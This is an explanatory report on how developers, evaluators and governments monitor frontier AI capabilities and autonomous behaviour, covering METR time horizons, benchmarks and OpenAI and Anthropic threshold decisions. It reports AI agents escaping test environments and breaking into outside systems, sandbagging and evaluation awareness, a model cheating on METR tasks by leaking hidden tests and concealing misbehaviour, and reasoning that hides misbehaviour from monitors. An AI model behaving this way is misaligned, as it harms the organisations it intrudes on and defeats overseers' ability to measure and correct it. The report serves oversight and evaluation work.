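# How governments and developers monitor new capabilities and autonomous behaviour in frontier AI

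## What is monitored, and who does the monitoring

Monitoring frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI models can do and what they do without instructions. Developers do much of this monitoring because they hold the models and the records of what they have done. Contracted evaluators, government testing institutes, regulators and victims of incidents see other evidence. The subject became more urgent in 2026, after AI agents escaped their test environments and got into outside companies' systems, as the research organisation GovAI describes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

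### Frontier models and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write text, produce code and solve maths problems, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job each. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers have looked for a fixed threshold. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Such a threshold may not stay useful for long. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations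 doesn't include.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes or a command line, so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Surrounding software passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results, and the model then produces the next step. An agent with a command line and a network connection may be able to break into a server, whereas a model without tools can only describe how to do it.

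A model acquires its abilities through training rather than explicit programming. Developers feed it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until it does well at a mathematical objective such as predicting the next word. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Bengio and colleagues call capabilities "emergent" when they arise unexpectedly in this process and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up. Inspecting the finished model is of limited help, because many parameters together produce any given behaviour, and researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

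Developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, and they cannot test everything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after its release. Better tools or more time to reason before answering can also bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed, even when the model's parameters have not changed.

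### Capability, propensity and event

Monitoring covers capabilities, propensities and events. A capability is something a model can do when it is set to do it, such as breaking into a test server when an evaluator tells it to. A propensity is a tendency to do something without being told to. If the evaluator asks only for a summary of some password-protected files and the model attacks the server to get them, that is evidence of a propensity. If the model breaks into a real company's server, that is an event.

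*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". A model that fails to break into a test server may lack the skill, or it may have had a poor prompt or poor tools. Researchers have also seen models perform worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging. Although a success proves the capability, a failure is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it. For this reason, evaluators put work into elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

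Propensities are harder to assess, and the methods are newer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use or with safety standards. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests for unsafe propensities by giving models simulated tools that stand in for dangerous capabilities and checking whether the models use them. Under pressure, models often chose the high-risk tools, including models that could not have carried out the actions unaided. A propensity can therefore exist before the capability does, although choosing a simulated tool is weaker evidence than using a real one.

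Propensities also call for different mathematics from capabilities. Standard models of test performance assume that more ability is always better. In the simplest version, the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. For propensities, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) replaces this rising curve with one that rises and then falls. It gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, so a reckless system and an overcautious one both choose badly. The paper's experiments cover four traits, including risk aversion, and find that systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differ. Two models with equal hacking skill may therefore behave quite differently when they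 encounter the same locked server, and a test of skill alone will not show that difference.

An event is the firmest evidence of the three, since it shows that a model could do something and did it outside a test. But an event alone doesn't show why the model did it. If a customer ordered a break-in, the event is a case of misuse and isn't evidence of what the model does unprompted. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports Anthropic's account of one case of misuse, a Russian espionage operation in which agents rebuilt their malware whenever security software detected it. An unauthorised action is one an agent takes outside the scope its operator set. (A later section covers how laws and official guidance define these terms.) An event also doesn't give a rate. One break-in in a thousand runs is a very different finding from one in ten million, but the two can't be told apart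 without knowing the number of runs.

### Where the evidence arises

Monitoring begins before release, when the developer tests the model. The developer sees the results before anyone else, unless it has hired an outside evaluator or given access to a government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or its American counterpart, CAISI. In California, a developer must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments in a report before it releases a frontier model, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Incidents can also occur during testing. In July 2026, AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its own systems, which led to an investigation into what agents had done in one of its cybersecurity tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

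Models can take actions long before their public release. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, an agent may work through many tasks with real tools. Staff also use new models for their own programming and research. At this stage, usually only the developer can observe the models, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI uses probes to detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript of a run to decide whether a person needs to step in. Regulators receive at most summaries of the risks of internal use. California's law,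 which CounselStack reproduces, provides a confidential channel for these summaries, and New York's regulator expects them every quarter.

After a model is released, the activity to monitor is customers' use of it. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* defines monitoring an agent as following its actions as they happen, rather than only checking the finished work. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can do this for the traffic that passes through them. Customers should also be well placed to monitor an agent because they know what it was supposed to do, but the security specialists in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* say that many firms lack a clear view of their own AI systems. The developer may see none of the activity of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

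Customer traffic also matters for the copying of models, which governments try to police too. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, usually stronger, model and requires only answers from the stronger one. Weight theft takes the stored parameters, which gives the thief the model itself.

The last source is the people an AI system affects. A company may notice an intruder in its network before the developer knows that an agent has strayed. The company may be unable to tell that the intruder is an AI agent, or whose agent it is, and GovAI wants the law to require more reliable attribution. Members of the public, as well as developers, can use California's reporting channel. Unofficial collections also record incidents. ITWeb reports that one of these, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, lists 30 incidents since 2022, though it can include only those that somebody noticed and disclosed.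 According to GovAI, as of September 2026 the public had learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

### Access, coverage and disclosure

How much any of these observers can see depends first on access, to the model and to its logs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide an evaluator's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels:

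| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some access beyond that | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internals | Comprehensive |

In the server test, an evaluator with the lowest level of access sees that the model did not attack. One with the highest level can also look for signs of evaluation awareness, which means that the model recognised the test and behaved accordingly. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Outside access also depends on permission, and politics can interrupt it. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*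 reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until after American testing. The British government says that it has since worked with the White House to keep its access.

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a person or program examines. OpenAI says it now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of Codex, its programming agent. This claim is about coverage, and a monitor can still miss problems in the activity it examines. Past activity can be examined only if someone has kept the logs, which is why GovAI recommends that rules specify what data developers must preserve. It also wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, events that did not become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

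The largest gap in coverage may be outside the frontier companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The paper also reports that users had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments. A reporting system built around a handful of large developers will catch little of this activity. It is still reasonable to start with those developers, since the most capable models appear there first, but that does not justify limiting reporting to them.

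Disclosure determines who learns what the observer found. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from the formal notification of an authority about a particular incident. A confidential notification can inform a regulator without warning other developers, who may then repeat the mistake. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets and security, but withholding it can also hide poor practice.

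*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses that phrase for how California's SB 53 tries to manage this. The companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the claims. At the federal level, disclosure has depended more on goodwill. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic itself told the government in October 2026 about unintended actions by models it was testing. The White House's new AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and within days it assigned an official to design a disclosure process.

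### From voluntary commitments to law

The institutions that monitor frontier AI are new. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House internal and external testing of their systems before release. That November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States announced the testing institutes that became AISI and CAISI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish safety frameworks, which typically set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. The EU's AI Act entered into force the same year, and a code of practice with provisions on evaluations and serious incident reporting followed in 2025. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53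 September 2025*, and the law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Federal measures remain voluntary, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name reflects President Trump's order that the government use that term for AI. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or pre-release tests, but none has become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with the European rules up to June 2026, finds that they agree in broad outline but still differ on key definitions and scope.

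## METR's time horizon as a measure of capability over time

Capability thresholds and reporting rules are more useful if someone can measure how fast models are improving. Ordinary tests do this poorly because models soon reach the top of any fixed test, and scores on different tests aren't comparable. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

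The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, using human time as the unit. It doesn't show how long an agent can work alone, a misreading that one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put first in a list of corrections. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR uses human time because it predicts well whether a model will succeed. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that this is because agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

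### Timing people and fitting the curve

The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

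These people start each task without prior knowledge of the project. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

METR then connects the model to its tools and adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, a step called elicitation. It runs the model six times on each task in the main set, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original method. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

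The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the standard curve of ability against difficulty from the previous section, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success.

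For example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. Putting these figures into the formula gives β × log₂(289/27) = ln(0.8/0.2). The logarithm on the left is 3.42 and the right-hand side is 1.386, so β is about 0.405. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.405, or about two thirds.

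A model with a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes, or nearly five hours, is predicted to fail almost three in ten tasks that take a person one hour. A one-hour task is log₂(289/60), or 2.27, doublings below that horizon, and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^−0.92), or about 71%.

### The objection to the 50% bar

That failure rate is the basis of a common complaint. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that 50% success is very valuable when a person checks the output and keeps only what works, but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. Unattended commercial use would need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, 95% success corresponds to tasks of about two minutes, and 99% to about seven seconds.

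METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. The seven-second figure above is an extrapolation with this weakness. METR does publish 80% horizons, which have grown at much the same rate as the 50% ones, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. It also points out that a 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

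The reply works for the rate of growth, but a company deciding whether to leave an agent unattended still can't rely on the headline figure. The 50% success threshold makes more sense for monitoring dangerous capabilities, because an agent that can break into a server on half its attempts is already a serious problem, especially if it can try again.

### The series and its doubling times

METR has revised its time horizon estimates twice, once after replacing its task suite and once to correct a mistake. The new suite, released in January 2026 as part of Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). When METR re-estimated 14 models, older ones mostly came out lower and recent ones higher, with GPT-5 up by 55%.

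On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. Too strong a penalty flattens the curve, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The newsletter Natural 20 gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours before the correction. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about 12 hours after it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The table lists the versions separately, and several of the corrected figures are rounded values from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

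| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | Time Horizon 1.1, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | about 4 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | – |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | about 3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | about 6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 14.5 h | about 12 h |
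| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | – | – | at least 16 h |

The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's January estimate was 196 days, or about seven months, since 2019, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These rates imply that the time horizon is multiplied each year by about 3.6, 7 and 17, respectively. The estimates also depend on the tasks used; the original suite gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. All of these estimates predate the March correction.

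The fastest rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. The recent trend also rests on little data. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong essay, points out that most of the progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. A developer could raise its score considerably by training on the few kinds of work those tasks involve.

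Even so, forecasters who allowed for a faster trend have been surprised. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the following month, she called her forecast much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

### Reaching the top of the suite

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its horizon. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Timothy Lee, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

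Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In its report on the model, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

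METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

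No way of scoring these runs is neutral. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate the model's skill. Counting it as a success credits the model for a skill the task wasn't meant to test, although the ability to find holes in a test environment matters for security. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

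METR used other evidence to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. The trend is weak evidence, since a new measurement is supposed to check whether the trend still holds. The report was also not fully independent, because OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve it. METR says that their review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

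### Newer measures

METR has been building measures with higher ceilings. In July 2026 it introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up costs humans about $2,500, but this figure is very uncertain. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%. The measure has no pass mark, but so far it covers only one narrow problem.

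By September METR was assessing Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a version of that contest and a test of conceptual reasoning. In its summary of that work, METR (2026) asks whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, which matters more for risk than the model's exact place on the old time-horizon curve.

In November METR updated its time-horizon plot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,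 and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This split may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which is available for code and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction. A suite of automatically checked tasks therefore measures models on the kind of work where training has helped them most.

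From August to October 2026, METR also worked inside Anthropic to estimate the pace of progress, with access to information about training and computing power and to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic using AI in its own research, but this estimate is also very uncertain. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

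### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks to get around the limits of any one suite. Its Epoch Capabilities Index fits a single curve of ability against difficulty to models' scores across these benchmarks, giving each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. When a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones can extend the scale. The scale sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

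The index can therefore rank models that METR's suite no longer separates, but its points have no everyday meaning and don't translate into hours of work. A single number can also hide differences between fields. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the index.

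### Skills and tendencies outside the tests

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In the original study, no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably about three hours at most, when models had already reached 12 hours or more on METR's suite.

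Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the benchmark badly overstates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening. He is right about the level of capability, although part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own projects. The evidence on growth is less clear. Naam relies on the 80% horizon, but around 50%, OpenAI's figures imply growth close to METR's recent trend. The log odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by about 1.05 between March and October. In October, doubling a task's length lowered the log odds by about 0.46, so the rise is equivalent to a little over two doublings in seven months. This calculation is rough because the task lengths are estimates and the mix of tasks may have changed.

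The suite omits some skills altogether, so it can't show whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or talk a person into handing over a password. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A government worried about a particular danger therefore needs tests for that danger, like the cyber tasks for which AISI calculates its own doubling times.

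The time horizon also can't show propensity, because every task tells the agent what to do. METR's scoring even removes some of the evidence, since a model that cheats gets a zero, as does one that tries honestly and fails. That difference could matter a great deal once models have access to real systems. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating separately, along with its attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because it thought OpenAI would probably also catch more serious tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and it says that tests before release can't resolve this without deep access to the developer's internal systems. When METR investigated July's attack on Hugging Face, it studied what the agents had done.

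## Developers' own tests: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

Developers set capability thresholds to tie test results to decisions, because a longer time horizon doesn't in itself oblige them to do anything. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability in words. The company chooses tests as proxies for that ability, judges from the results whether a model has crossed the threshold, and strengthens its safeguards if it has.

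### From test scores to a classification

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI can't test that directly without helping someone create one. Instead, it assumes a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main things holding novices back and tests whether a model can make up for that lack.

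OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives results for four such tests. In three of them, the pass mark is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fourth tests tacit knowledge (what people usually learn only by doing the work), and its pass mark is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
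|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the tests if refusals count as successes, and two if they don't. OpenAI uses the higher figures because it trains its models to refuse some of these questions, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. It also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it therefore treats Astra as High, but says laboratory studies could still change that conclusion.

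A model is rated Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four tests for this level. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set three of those pass marks, and admits that they were difficult to set. A classification can be wrong even when the scores are accurate, because the company may have misjudged what holds attackers back or set the pass mark too high or too low.

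### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Hardened systems have extra defences against intrusion. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

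On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training. Other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

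OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model turns known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into attacks. Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of its ability. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

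OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another internal test, with 22 pieces of software, Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

These benchmarks mostly use known flaws or isolated components, but the threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. The strongest evidence comes from two longer trials in OpenAI's laboratory, one on a widely used browser and one on the core of an operating system. Astra received a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 helper agents. Security experts supervised the trials for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

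Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, though the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

Outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The difference from OpenAI's own results may be due to the large amount of computing OpenAI used in its trials, the choice of targets, or both.

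The definition also requires success against "many" hardened systems, but the two long trials covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether those results, together with the benchmarks, implied success elsewhere. Its cautious reading is sensible, because wrongly declaring a model safe would do more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. The judgement is still open to bias in both directions, since OpenAI could benefit from the looser restrictions of a lower classification or from the publicity a higher one gives to its product's power.

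### Safeguards and the decision to release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. Crossing the threshold had delayed parts of the work and changed the terms of release. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. An access programme for people defending computer systems, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow.

When users asked for a working demonstration of a security flaw, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of the requests and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. Even the Daybreak Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

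OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides. Their evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies looked for ways past the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways past them, which the company then tried to block.

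On the other side, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI responds that Astra is also less likely to misbehave, and that it sees monitoring as a second layer of protection. No single score can settle whether that trade-off is acceptable, so weighing the safeguards is even more a matter of judgement than the classification itself.

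### Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's thresholds

The same hacking skill can trigger a formal threshold at OpenAI but only a product restriction at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, lists the areas it tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy as chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, meaning serious harm from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The list does not include cyber-attacks. Anthropic instead restricts them through the versions of a model it offers, as it did with one released in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the public version blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners get a version without those blocks, called Mythos 5.

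Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI similarly classified Astra as High but not Critical, and both companies separate the two levels by whether the threat is new.

Anthropic often reaches such conclusions by comparing a model with an earlier one. In July, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves work and is reasonable when two models are similar. But any mistake about the earlier model carries over, and overall similarity can hide a gain in one dangerous skill. Confidence in the earlier model can also fall. Anthropic's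 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, cites increased uncertainty after incidents during cyber evaluations.

In its assessment of Opus 5.5, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI research that it could attribute to AI. METR's estimate from inside the company, described in the previous section, suggests that the result was close to the threshold. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). Applying the same share to METR's plausible range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, gives about 1.2 to 2.6, and a doubling is well within that range. The comparison is loose, because METR measured progress on well-defined tasks and Anthropic's threshold concerns research as a whole.

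### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic used to rely on its staff's impressions to judge a model's autonomy. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6, the company based its conclusion about that model mainly on an internal survey of 16 people, because the model had scored close to the maximum on the tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

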